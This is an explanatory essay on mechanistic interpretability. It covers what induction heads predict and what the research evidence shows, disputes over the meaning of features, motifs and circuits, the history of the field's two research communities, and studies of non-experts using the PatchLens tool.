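A specialist can use this account to estimate how well a small two-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and a standard induction head will predict each token in a repeated sequence. The model receives 50 different tokens drawn at random, then the same 50 in the same order. Nothing in the input indicates in advance that the sequence will repeat.

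Researchers measure this by the loss, in nats. The loss for one token is $-\ln p$, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 tokens has a loss of ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats, on any one of them.

| Token the model has to predict | Expected loss | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | about 6.9 nats, or higher | The tokens are random and none has occurred before. |
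| 51 (first of the repeat) | no better | Token 50 has no earlier occurrence to match. |
| 52 to 100 | much lower | The current token has occurred before, and the same token follows it again. |
| 101, if a third pass begins | much lower | The last token has occurred before, followed by the first. |

The loss on the first pass may be higher than 6.9 because a model trained on ordinary text gives more probability to words that fit together, and uneven probabilities can only raise the loss, on average, when the tokens are random. The fall begins at the second token of the repeat because the induction head has nothing to match until one token has repeated. In the last row, after token 100, the head matches that token to its earlier occurrence at position 50 and promotes what followed it, which was the start of the repeat.

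A specialist can also predict the effect of changing the set-up. If A occurred twice in the first pass, followed once by B and once by C, the head would find two matches and promote both B and C. If the second pass ran backwards, the head would still promote the token that followed each match in the first pass, when the correct token is the one that came before it, and the loss could rise above its level on the first pass.

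Ablations have predictable effects too. Without the previous-token head, the keys no longer contain information about the preceding token, so the induction head has nothing to match, and the loss on the second pass should return to roughly its first-pass level. If the experimenter then restores the missing output at position 8 only, the model should again predict the token at position 8 when it recurs, but no other repeated token.

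The specialist can make these predictions without the model's weights, but she can't predict how low the loss will go, because that depends on how strongly the heads promote the right token. If all other scores are equal, raising the right token's score by 6.9 gives it a probability of one half, and raising it by 9.1 gives it nine tenths. Only a calculation or a run of the model could show which increase is closer to the real one. De Regt's test requires neither, and the account is intelligible to her by that test because she has made several qualitative predictions.

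Someone who had only memorised that induction heads repeat things could also predict that the loss will fall. But without knowing how the heads work, he would have no reason to expect the fall at the second token rather than the first, and he could not predict the effect of removing a head in an earlier layer.

### Do models behave this way?

De Regt also requires the account to be empirically adequate, but part of the prediction is true by definition. Large models are too complicated for researchers to identify induction heads from the weights, so Olsson and colleagues define them by how they match and copy repeated random tokens. Heads selected this way therefore help a model repeat random tokens. The informative predictions concern how these heads work, which models have them, and what happens when someone removes them.

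The evidence is good for the smallest models. Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model random tokens repeated three times, and the heads attended where the account predicts. The weights also fitted the account, since the query-key parts matched identical tokens and the output-value parts copied them, though Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the summary statistic behind this conclusion is imperfect.

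They described the induction heads as "totally reliant" on the previous-token head, but they inferred this from the weights and did not report an experiment removing it. A later correction to their paper, prompted by a programming error, adds that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Removing the previous-token head might therefore damage those two heads without disabling them. The prediction that the loss returns to its first-pass level holds for the minimal circuit, but real models often have more than that circuit.

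Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed in the models with two or more layers and never in ordinary one-layer models, as the account requires. They also compared the models' predictions on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book before and after the heads formed. The models became much better at completing names that recur, such as "The Dursleys", but worse at "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times it appeared earlier in the paragraph. Although this is a single paragraph, the error is stronger evidence for the account than the improvement is, because many mechanisms would make a model better at predicting repeated names and far fewer would make it worse at this point.

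The timing is also fairly regular. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) examines previous-token heads, which attend to the preceding token, in Pythia, a family of open models with published snapshots from throughout training. Trott compared nine training runs at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In almost all runs, these heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens of text, but the layer they appeared in varied much more. Trott measured where the heads attend, not what they do for the model, so the results show that one part of the induction circuit forms reliably, but not that the whole circuit does.

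Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test of the prediction about repeated random tokens in larger models, in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. They studied four models with seven or eight billion parameters and ranked every attention head by how much it helps the model copy the next random token. They then disabled the highest-ranked heads by replacing their outputs with average values, and asked the models to copy lists of ten random tokens. Copying broke down in three of the models, but the results for the fourth, Pythia, were less clear. The prediction therefore holds up well in models thousands of times larger than those it was based on.

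The prediction about backward repeats also has some support. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained some of their models on text that included random sequences followed by the same sequences in reverse. Even then, heads that copy backwards barely developed. The best one scored about 0.04, on a scale where the best forward-copying heads in the smaller models scored close to 1.

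The mechanism suggests why backward copying would be harder than forward copying. In forward copying, position 8 has to contain information about position 7, which it can read because position 7 came earlier. The simplest form of backward copying would require position 7 to contain information about position 8, which it cannot read because position 8 comes later. A network could still copy backward by attending to the earlier copy of the current token and retrieving the token before that copy.

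### The larger claim about in-context learning

Induction heads became famous because Olsson and colleagues connected them with in-context learning, a more useful skill than repeating random tokens. In-context learning is a model's ability to do better on the later part of a text by using the earlier part, with no change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers.

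If a head can match A with an earlier A and promote B, perhaps a head can also match A with something *similar* to A and promote something similar to B. If the As and Bs were English and French words, this would amount to translation. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found individual heads that passed the test on repeated random tokens and also did more abstract things. One helped to translate between English, French and German. Another matched the current line with earlier lines that followed the same template, and put about 65 per cent of its attention on the correct positions.

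Most of the evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" concerns timing. The paper measures in-context learning by subtracting a model's loss on the 500th token of a text from its loss on the 50th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats. Between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it jumped to about 0.4 nats and stayed there, which means that the model typically gave the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. In models whose architecture was altered to make induction heads easier to form, both the heads and in-context learning appeared earlier.

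Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time, in more than 50,000 ablations. In small models without multilayer perceptrons, nearly all of the measured in-context learning came from induction heads. They did no ablations on their largest models and described the evidence there as correlational. They acknowledged that their hypothesis went well beyond the strongest evidence for it.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports that after the jump, the difference was about 0.4 nats in nearly every model, from those with two layers to the one with 13 billion parameters. This should have made readers cautious about the measure, because larger models generally learn much more from examples in a prompt than tiny ones do. A measure that gives them all nearly the same score is probably missing something that most people mean by in-context learning.

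Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, therefore also measured few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains several worked examples of a task and then a new case. Given "hot, cold; tall, short; early", for instance, the model should continue with "late". They gave twelve models, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, ten examples per prompt in 19 tasks and counted the correct answers.

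Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, a type that other researchers described in 2023 and 2024. When the output of function-vector heads is averaged over many prompts about opposites and added to a run that contains no useful examples, the model tends to produce opposites anyway. The average seems to represent the task itself. To find the induction heads, Yin and Steinhardt used 50 random tokens repeated once, practically the same set-up as in the worked example above.

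At first, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing randomly chosen heads. But induction heads and function-vector heads are not entirely separate. In seven of the twelve models, no head was in the top two per cent for both types, and in the others the overlap was between 5 and 15 per cent. Even so, the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than at least 90 per cent of all heads. Removing many induction heads therefore also removes some function-vector heads.

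Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the leading function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this hurt performance about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the leading induction heads still caused a large drop in performance. The gap grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two types of head mattered about equally.

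The order was reversed on Olsson's measure, the difference between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. The two papers therefore contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Induction heads help a model predict the later parts of a long text, where names and phrases recur, but they are not the main mechanism by which a larger model picks up a task from examples.

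Induction heads may still matter for how few-shot learning develops. In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads appeared at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had earlier behaved like induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt found none that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction heads help the network learn the more complicated function-vector mechanism. That would explain why few-shot accuracy starts to improve at about the time induction heads form. Testing it would require preventing induction heads from forming and observing how function-vector heads and few-shot accuracy develop without them.

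### Copying words and copying meanings

Feucht and colleagues found a different limit to the original idea. Translation is difficult for a head that copies one token at a time, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. The researchers therefore looked for heads that copy whole words.

Feucht and colleagues tested whether individual heads affect the token after the next one. The word "waxwing", for example, might consist of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". Just before the model had to produce "w", they patched the output of a single head from a run in which "waxwing" had appeared earlier into a run in which it had not, then checked whether "ax" became more likely one step later. A head that copies only the next token should have little effect on the one after it. Some heads did have an effect, and these tended to attend to the last token of the earlier word,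 where other research suggests that models store the meaning of the whole word. Feucht and colleagues call these concept induction heads, as opposed to token induction heads.

With token induction heads disabled, the models could no longer copy random tokens but could still translate lists of words and supply synonyms and antonyms. Disabling concept induction heads impaired translation, synonyms and antonyms much more than verbatim copying. The models could still copy ordinary English words in both cases, since either type of head can copy them. When Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 token induction heads in Llama-2-7b and asked it to repeat a sentence, it produced a paraphrase. Another model, given a few lines of code, rewrote a loop in a more compact form.

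They also patched the outputs of concept induction heads from one translation prompt into another. In one case, the first prompt asked for the Italian translation of the Spanish word for "child", and the second asked for the Chinese translation of a Japanese word with a different meaning. After the patch, the model answered the second prompt with the Chinese word for "child", so the heads had carried over the meaning but not the target language.

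These results support the hunch that models also match and copy at the level of meaning, but they count against the assumption that the heads that do this are generally the same ones that copy literal tokens. Only a few heads ranked high on both measures, and the translating head that Olsson and colleagues found in their largest model may have been one of them. A specialist in 2022 who expected that removing the heads that copy random tokens would break translation would have been wrong about these models.

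### When other heads can do the same work

If removing a head makes no difference, the model may not use that head, or other heads may do the same job. Ablation alone cannot distinguish these cases. Even when removing a head does make a difference, a head of the same kind may be dispensable in another model that has more of them.

Sabry and Belz encountered this when they tried to produce induction heads deliberately. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation for all models of a given size. They trained some models only on ordinary text and others also on short sequences of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens, which appeared frequently at first and then gradually less often. They then removed the strongest induction heads from every layer, or the same number of random heads, and measured the change in a few-shot score.

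| Parameters | Ordinary text: induction heads removed | Ordinary text: random heads removed | With repeated sequences: induction heads removed | With repeated sequences: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At every size, removing the induction heads hurt the performance of models trained on ordinary text more than that of models also trained on repeated sequences. In the two smaller sizes, the extra training produced slightly more induction heads and made them appear in earlier layers, but it did not improve performance on few-shot tasks. Sabry and Belz conclude that a model does not necessarily depend on a mechanism that is visible in it. They suggest that the repeated sequences produced several interchangeable heads, so weaker ones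 could serve as backups when the strongest were removed.

It is plausible that weaker heads take over after the ablation, but the experiment does not establish it. That would require measuring what those heads contribute before and after the ablation. If their contribution grows, they are compensating, but if it stays the same, they were sharing the work all along. The residual stream makes compensation possible because later heads read what earlier heads have written, so removing one head changes the input to all the heads after it.

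Removing random heads from the smallest ordinary model raised its score by 17 per cent, which suggests the results are very noisy. At one billion parameters, the model trained on ordinary text had both stronger induction heads and better few-shot results, which doesn't quite fit the conclusion. Sabry and Belz also selected heads by their induction scores alone, so some of the heads they removed may also have carried function vectors. That could explain why they found a clear effect, while Yin and Steinhardt, who separated the two types of head, found hardly any in slightly larger models.

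### Predictions for an unfamiliar model

The claim that induction heads drive most in-context learning passes the qualitative prediction test about as easily as the claim about repeated random tokens, but its prediction is false for few-shot tasks in the larger models that Yin and Steinhardt tested. Examples in a prompt form a pattern and induction heads continue patterns, so anyone who understands the mechanism can infer that a model without them should be bad at learning from examples. Caloric theory also made it easy to reason to wrong results. The broad claim still circulates. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review by Sawant and Krejčí (2026), describes the mechanism as widely considered a fundamental building block of in-context learning.

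A specialist could be fairly confident that a seven-billion-parameter transformer she has never seen has heads that copy repeated random tokens, that they formed early in training, and that disabling enough of them would ruin its ability to copy nonsense while leaving most of its ability to translate. She could expect its few-shot performance to depend more on function-vector heads than on the copying heads. She would need to examine the model to identify these heads, and she would be unwise to promise that removing any single head, even the strongest previous-token head, would stop the copying.

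A specialist should be less confident in her predictions about much larger models. The largest model in these studies has 13 billion parameters, and nobody removed heads from it. The importance of induction heads for few-shot learning changed considerably between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, and she could not have predicted this from the mechanism alone.

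## Do specialists mean the same thing by features, motifs and circuits?

When specialists study an unfamiliar network, they usually look for patterns of connection they have seen elsewhere, which they call motifs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) took the word from systems biology, where a motif is a pattern that recurs in networks of genes or neurons. Biologists who understand one such pattern can more easily understand every network that contains it.

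### Two motifs

The best-known motifs come from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, including about a hundred kinds of dog. Each of its neurons detects one pattern anywhere in the image. The earlier of two connected neurons excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

A dog's head looks different from the left and from the right, but the network has to recognise it either way. According to Olah and colleagues, it does so in three stages:

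1. Some neurons respond to parts of a head that faces left, and a mirror-image set responds to parts of a head that faces right.
2. Over several layers, each set builds up a more complete view. Neurons for a head with a neck, for example, respond only if the head is on the correct side of the neck. The two sets also inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast.
3. A later neuron receives excitation from both sets, so it responds to a dog's head facing either way.

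This motif is a union over cases, rather than a cruder check for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. A specialist who recognises it can therefore expect, without working through the weights, that a scrambled face will excite the final neuron less than a normal one. She can also expect that removing the left-facing neurons will harm recognition of left-facing dogs more than recognition of right-facing dogs, though she should allow for some connections that bypass both sets of neurons. The same motif occurs much earlier in the network, where some neurons respond to an edge whichever side of it is darker, because detectors for both cases excite them.

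Equivariance is a motif that saves even more work. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe a family of ten neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves, each at a different orientation. If someone rotates the image by 36 degrees, the response moves from one detector to the next. In symbols,

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

where *x* is a patch of the image and *f*(*x*) is the list of ten responses. On the left, *g* rotates the patch. On the right, it shifts the list by one place.

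The weights have the same symmetry. The curve detectors get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before, which excite later detectors with the same orientation and inhibit those with the opposite one. Suppose there are ten of these simpler detectors. That makes 100 pairs, each with a 5-by-5 grid of weights, so a specialist would have 2,500 numbers to study. But if the weights depend only on the angle between the two detectors, there are just ten different grids and the other 90 are rotated copies, so she can study 250 numbers and spot-check the rest.

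Olah and colleagues compare this to discovering that a programmer pasted the same function into many places in a program. Recognising the motif saves work only after someone has found the family, which can take a lot of searching. Some families have gaps, and one member may be wired slightly differently. A specialist who recognises a motif therefore has a good hypothesis about the neurons she hasn't examined, but she still has to test it.

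The word "motif" has become looser. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, calls it a fuzzy notion. One of his examples is neuron splitting, in which a larger model has several features where a smaller model has one. A small model might have one neuron for characters in hexadecimal code, and a larger model a separate neuron for each of the sixteen characters. This is a relation between two models rather than a pattern of connection within a circuit. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, use "motif" for features and circuits that recur across models and tasks. A union over cases, by contrast, can occur many times inside a single model.

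### What counts as a feature

Specialists disagree more seriously about features. In *Zoom In*, a feature is a function that assigns a number to each input, and in practice it is a neuron or a direction. Nanda defines a feature as a property of the input, such as "this text is Python code", and says that examples convey the idea better than any definition. For Barez and colleagues, a feature is any representation in the model that corresponds to a concept people can interpret, and it may be a curved surface in activation space instead of a direction. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) define a feature as a subspace, such as a line or a plane, whether or not people can interpret it. A direction that nobody can interpret is therefore a feature for Joshi and colleagues but not for Barez and colleagues.

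The word "feature" causes some confusion because specialists use it for two things. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend distinguishing the *vehicle* of a representation from its *content*, as philosophers do. The vehicle is something in the model, such as a neuron, and the content is what it represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Someone who asks whether a model has a feature for the user's mood is asking about content, while someone who asks whether features are neurons or directions is asking about vehicles.

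The explanation of a circuit can depend on whether specialists look for a feature in a single neuron or across several. In one layer of InceptionV1, a neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and believe that it lets the network use fewer neurons.

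A made-up example with two neurons, A and B, shows how this can work. A poodle activates only A, a terrier activates only B, and a car activates both, always with strength 1. The next layer can still tell the three apart by computing

$$\text{poodle} = \max(0, A - B), \quad \text{terrier} = \max(0, B - A), \quad \text{car} = \max(0, A + B - 1)$$

If features are neurons, A is a poodle-and-car feature, B is a terrier-and-car feature, and the layer has no car feature. If features are directions, the layer does have a car feature, which is the direction in which A and B increase together. Both descriptions fit the numbers, but they suggest different ablations. A researcher who treats neurons as features might set A to zero, while one who treats directions as features might remove the car direction by subtracting the average of A and B from each.

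| Image | Output of the intact network | Output without neuron A | Output without the car direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | poodle | nothing | poodle |
| Terrier | terrier | terrier | terrier |
| Car | car | terrier | nothing |

Without neuron A, a car activates only B, so the network classifies it as a terrier. A researcher who had tested A only on pictures of dogs and labelled it the poodle neuron would not have expected this. Removing the car direction instead stops the network from recognising cars but doesn't affect its recognition of dogs. In real networks, many more features share the same neurons, so removing one direction usually disturbs others. Superposition can cause errors even in this example, because a poodle and a terrier in the same place activate both neurons and the network classifies them as a car.

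Circuit diagrams of transformers often use larger units as nodes, such as whole attention heads. A head can write in 64 or more directions at once, so, as Nanda notes, it isn't obvious what it would mean for a head to represent a feature. In this example, the equivalent would be to treat A and B as a single node. Removing that node would leave the network unable to recognise anything in the table, and the diagram would not show how the pair distinguishes cars from dogs.

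In practice, researchers have to find the right directions themselves. One popular method is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers also call these directions features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) treats the relation between these features and human concepts as an open question, and Joshi and colleagues add that more than one dictionary may reconstruct the activations well.

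Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. They note that biologists study molecules, cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which is the real level, and they would judge a division by how well it helps researchers predict and change the network's behavior. This is close to de Regt's view, and the two-neuron network partly supports it, since a competent researcher could predict the effects of both ablations. But for a specific purpose, such as making the network ignore cars without changing its response to dogs, one division can be clearly better than another.

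### Circuits without an agreed definition

The meaning of "circuit" has changed as researchers have moved to different kinds of networks. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues drew connections only between adjacent layers. In a transformer, every component can read what any earlier component has added to the residual stream, so a circuit can include a connection that skips thirty layers.

Specialists also disagree about how much a circuit has to explain. Nanda lists the induction circuit as end-to-end, meaning it covers the whole route from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, report that some researchers want to reserve "mechanistic" for complete routes. They argue that induction heads alone would then not qualify, because someone would still have to explain how the model identifies "ABABA" as a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to the earlier B to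 predicting B. Specialists who classify their best-understood example in opposite ways are probably using different definitions.

According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, the field still has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. Many researchers rely instead on informal assumptions, for example that a network's circuits together carry out algorithms people can describe. The paper predicts that a theory of learning will solve a number of problems within the next decade, including how to define features formally.

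Two papers can also use the same word for findings of different strength. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. Suppose one team finds that the activations at some layer predict whether a chat model will refuse a request, and another finds that changing those activations changes how often it refuses. Both teams might say they have found where the model represents refusal. But the first team has only found a correlation, so changing the activations might have no effect. The second team has found an effect, but it might not hold for a new kind of prompt.

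### How two communities came to study the same models

"Mechanistic" is as ambiguous as the other terms. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses. It can mean research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network or, more loosely, any research on a network's internals. It can also mean any work a particular community produces, whatever the method. In the broadest use, it covers all research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

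Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits in image networks from the dominant way of interpreting those networks in 2020, which was to highlight the pixels that most affected the output. In 2021, the researchers around him turned to language models. The name no longer distinguished their work there, because specialists in natural language processing had been analysing the internals of language models since at least 2016. These specialists studied individual neurons, attention patterns and the geometry of activations, and from 2018 they had their own popular workshop, BlackboxNLP.

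The newcomers mostly did not know this literature. Many came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning, because they believed that advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding it would help. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their findings on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack channels, and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous progress. Many language researchers did not know this community existed.

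When the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences, the older community complained that they were presenting known methods as new. The complaint was often about probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher at MIT, joked in 2023 that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". The history of activation patching was equally confused. Nanda classified the technique as mechanistic, but he credited it to a 2022 paper that used it to edit a model, and he classified that paper as non-mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the technique's use on neural networks to two papers from 2020.

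Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older tradition, and much of their evidence for the quarrel comes from social media posts, where disagreements tend to appear at their sharpest. They also assign papers to communities by the lead authors' background and contacts, so it is unsurprising that the communities are socially separate. None of this undermines their finding that the newer community repeatedly overlooked relevant earlier work. Publication dates make it easy to check which work came first.

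The two groups have moved closer since then. Researchers from the older community now use the label "mechanistic", partly because students and funders like it, and speak at mechanistic interpretability workshops. The 2025 survey of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues has co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several non-profit groups and universities including MIT, Harvard and Northeastern. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka think the clash led to a productive exchange, and note that researchers now often count probing as a mechanistic method. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple, boring and effective.

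These are signs of agreement about methods and colleagues more than about definitions. Researchers are also newly divided between those who still hope to explain fully how networks work and those who want interventions that help with particular problems. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team now chooses tasks on which it can measure progress, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole models. A researcher who wants useful interventions can be satisfied with a direction that reliably changes a model's behaviour, while one who wants a full explanation will also ask how the network computes it.

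### How newcomers learn the toolkit

An outsider can do much of the work of becoming a specialist alone and for free. Nanda wrote his glossary because the field's terms were scattered across many papers, and he adds intuitions, pitfalls and opinions to the definitions. He also created TransformerLens, a software library for examining transformers, and provides template code for building a working copy of GPT-2. He recommends learning the mathematics through exercises, since the aim is intuition.

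Nanda describes one skill as a "key mental move", which is to think of the same activation both as a geometric object and as different lists of numbers. The two-neuron network shows what he means. A newcomer sees the values of A and B. A specialist can also describe the same state by the average of A and B and by half the difference between them:

| Image | A | B | Average | Half the difference |
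|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Terrier | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the new description, only the last column distinguishes the two dogs. Removing the car direction sets the average to zero and leaves the last column unchanged, so a specialist can see without computing any outputs that the network will still tell poodles from terriers. A reader can learn what a direction is in a minute, but needs practice to think of changing the description when the numbers look confusing.

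Other skills are harder to learn alone. Nanda writes that mechanistic interpretability feels distinct from neighbouring fields in its culture, its "research taste" and the kinds of evidence people care about, and he describes this as an attempt to put vibes into words. Research taste includes being able to tell whether an odd result is worth a month's work or is probably a bug. People usually learn this from each other. Saphra and Wiegreffe identify the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, as a key way into the field since 2021 for people from outside machine learning.

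This is largely the training we would expect from de Regt's account, with worked examples and supervised practice where written rules run out. It also passes on the community's blind spots. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular guides often start their coverage of the literature in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could read everything they list and not learn why researchers had become wary of probes years earlier. The reason was that badly designed probes had appeared to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones.

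A search of academic databases will miss much of the field. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found just 23 publications from 2024. Much of the work had appeared on blogs and forums, and some researchers did not use the term "mechanistic interpretability".

### Whose skills count?

De Regt's qualitative prediction test concerns scientists in a given context, so anyone who applies it to circuits has to say which scientists. "Interpretability researchers" is too vague, because in 2022 it covered both people who had analysed language models for six years without tracing an induction circuit and people who could trace one but had never heard of BlackboxNLP.

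The split between the two communities doesn't mean they couldn't understand each other's explanations. Saphra and Wiegreffe think most early work in the older community would look familiar to anyone in the newer one. Their evidence covers what people read, where they published and whom they knew, but includes no test of what people could predict. The split mainly shows that community membership is a poor guide to skill.

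Readers' skills should therefore define the context. A linguist counts as a specialist on induction heads if she can work out what one head writes, which later head reads it, and what should happen if someone removes either, wherever she publishes. A regular reader of the Alignment Forum who knows all the terms but can't make such predictions doesn't qualify. The relevant skills also vary with the explanation. Someone who has only studied neurons one at a time might understand the explanation of curve detectors but get lost when an explanation uses directions.

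Researchers need to specify the skills that make someone a specialist before testing whether specialists can understand an explanation. If a specialist is defined as anyone who can use a circuit explanation, then circuit explanations are intelligible to specialists by definition, however obscure they are. Researchers could, for instance, ask people to trace several circuits that are already well understood, and then test the same people on a new explanation. If most of them can't use it to predict anything, the explanation is unintelligible in that context, and nobody can dismiss the result by saying that they weren't real specialists.

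### Can loose terms still be useful?

Many researchers would reply that a young science doesn't need strict definitions. Olah and colleagues make the slightly different argument that a strong claim is worth stating even if it may turn out to be false. Their example is Theodor Schwann, who in 1839 proposed that cells are the basic units of living things and that they form much as crystals do. He was badly wrong about how cells form, but biologists still accept the first claim.

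The history of equivariance supports the reply more directly. Olah and colleagues use the term more loosely than mathematicians do, applying it to families with missing members and even to detectors for long-snouted and short-snouted dogs. Even used this loosely, the concept helped them anticipate what a new network would learn. They trained a network designed so that half of its neurons came in sixteen rotated copies and the other half were unaffected by rotation. Its accuracy was very poor, but it learned counterparts of several families from InceptionV1, including detectors for curves, object boundaries and the way fur parts.

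This is decent evidence, though not as strong as it may sound. The design guaranteed rotated copies, so the only informative result is which features had them. The researchers, who call it a "pretty non-trivial prediction", also judged the resemblance themselves. Still, they could not have known which features to look for without the earlier work, and a stricter definition of equivariance would not obviously have helped.

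Loose terms work well among people who can inspect the same neurons and weights, because they can settle a misunderstanding by pointing to the ones they mean, but much less well for a reader who has only the written claim. If the developers of the two-neuron network reported that they had removed the car feature, a reader couldn't tell whether they had removed the car direction, which would leave the recognition of dogs intact, or every neuron that responds to cars, which would leave the network unable to recognise a dog.

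## Can people without training in the field use circuit explanations?

Outsiders can rarely inspect a network's neurons themselves, because most tools require programming and a working knowledge of transformers. Lincroft and colleagues built PatchLens, a website that requires neither. It lets people run two of the field's standard experiments on large open models by clicking and dragging.

Tests of PatchLens and similar tools show that outsiders can run such experiments. Other studies show that outsiders can often use a plain description of a feature to predict when it will be active. Nobody appears to have tested whether they can judge a claim about a circuit.

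### What a PatchLens user sees

The user types a prompt, and PatchLens displays a grid with a row for every token and a column for every layer. Each cell contains a word or part of a word. PatchLens finds these words with logit lens, a technique that a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. ("Logits" are the scores that a model gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities.)

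Logit lens applies unembedding, which a transformer normally uses only after the last layer, to the residual stream after an earlier layer $\ell$. With $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix, and leaving aside the rescaling of the vector, the scores are

$$\text{scores}_t^{(\ell)} = W_U\, x_t^{(\ell)}$$

The cell shows the token with the highest score. Because the residual stream is a running sum, this token would also have the highest final score if the later layers added nothing. But those layers do add to the sum, so the top token at layer 10 may no longer be the top token at layer 30.

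Clicking on a cell shows its ten highest-ranked tokens. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the cell for "Tower" at layer 20 lists "France" first and "Paris" third. Neither is a sensible guess at the word after "Tower", which is "is". These tokens suggest that the model has information about the tower's location at this point, but not that it uses this information. The lens can also miss information that the model does use, because that information may not show up among the top-ranked tokens.

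To find out whether the model uses the information, the user can try activation patching. She drags the "Tower" cell onto the grid for the Colosseum prompt, at the same layer. A third grid shows the patched run, with the changed cells coloured and "Paris" as the final prediction. She works only with words, although the patch replaces one vector of several thousand numbers with another.

### Philosophers with a logit lens

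Thirteen philosophy graduate students used logit lens in a programming notebook at Lincroft and colleagues' workshop, which came before PatchLens. They followed a tutorial and then investigated their own questions. Ten finished, and nine of those found signs of something interesting.

One student looked for gender stereotypes with the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". This is hard to interpret because the lens shows single tokens, so "steward" could itself be the start of "stewardess", which would fit the stereotype better. A specialist would probably check how the model splits these words into tokens, then try many other professions and reverse the order of the pairs. The student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions".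 Another student produced many variants of a prompt, but then had more graphs than they could look at.

Logit lens results usually appear as a heatmap, a grid of coloured cells. Ten of the thirteen students were at best slightly familiar with heatmaps, and the group struggled to connect the heatmap with the residual stream. PatchLens therefore draws arrows between the cells to show how the stream runs through the layers.

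The students also found it hard to decide how far to trust the technique. Several declined to give an opinion, or said that their trust came from talking to the instructors rather than from the results. Some students, the ones who had been most confident beforehand, became less confident that they could explain how a model produces text. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as recalibration, since the same students were making competent observations. That is plausible, but with so few students it is hard to rule out ordinary confusion.

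Ten students from a later year tried the first complete version of PatchLens for two hours. Nine of them rated it on a standard usability questionnaire, giving it an average score of 51.9 out of 100, well below the usual benchmark of 68. Several did not remember the difference between logit lens and activation patching from the introduction. The researchers responded by adding a walkthrough and more explanations inside the tool.

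### The trial against Transformer Explainer

Lincroft and colleagues then recruited people online who had no formal background in AI and randomly assigned them to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, a website that explains the parts of GPT-2 with animated diagrams. They analysed results from 61 participants. Transformer Explainer was a strong competitor. In an evaluation of 90 non-experts described in *Transformer Explainer* (2024), the website's users did better on a seven-question quiz than those who studied a blog post or a video.

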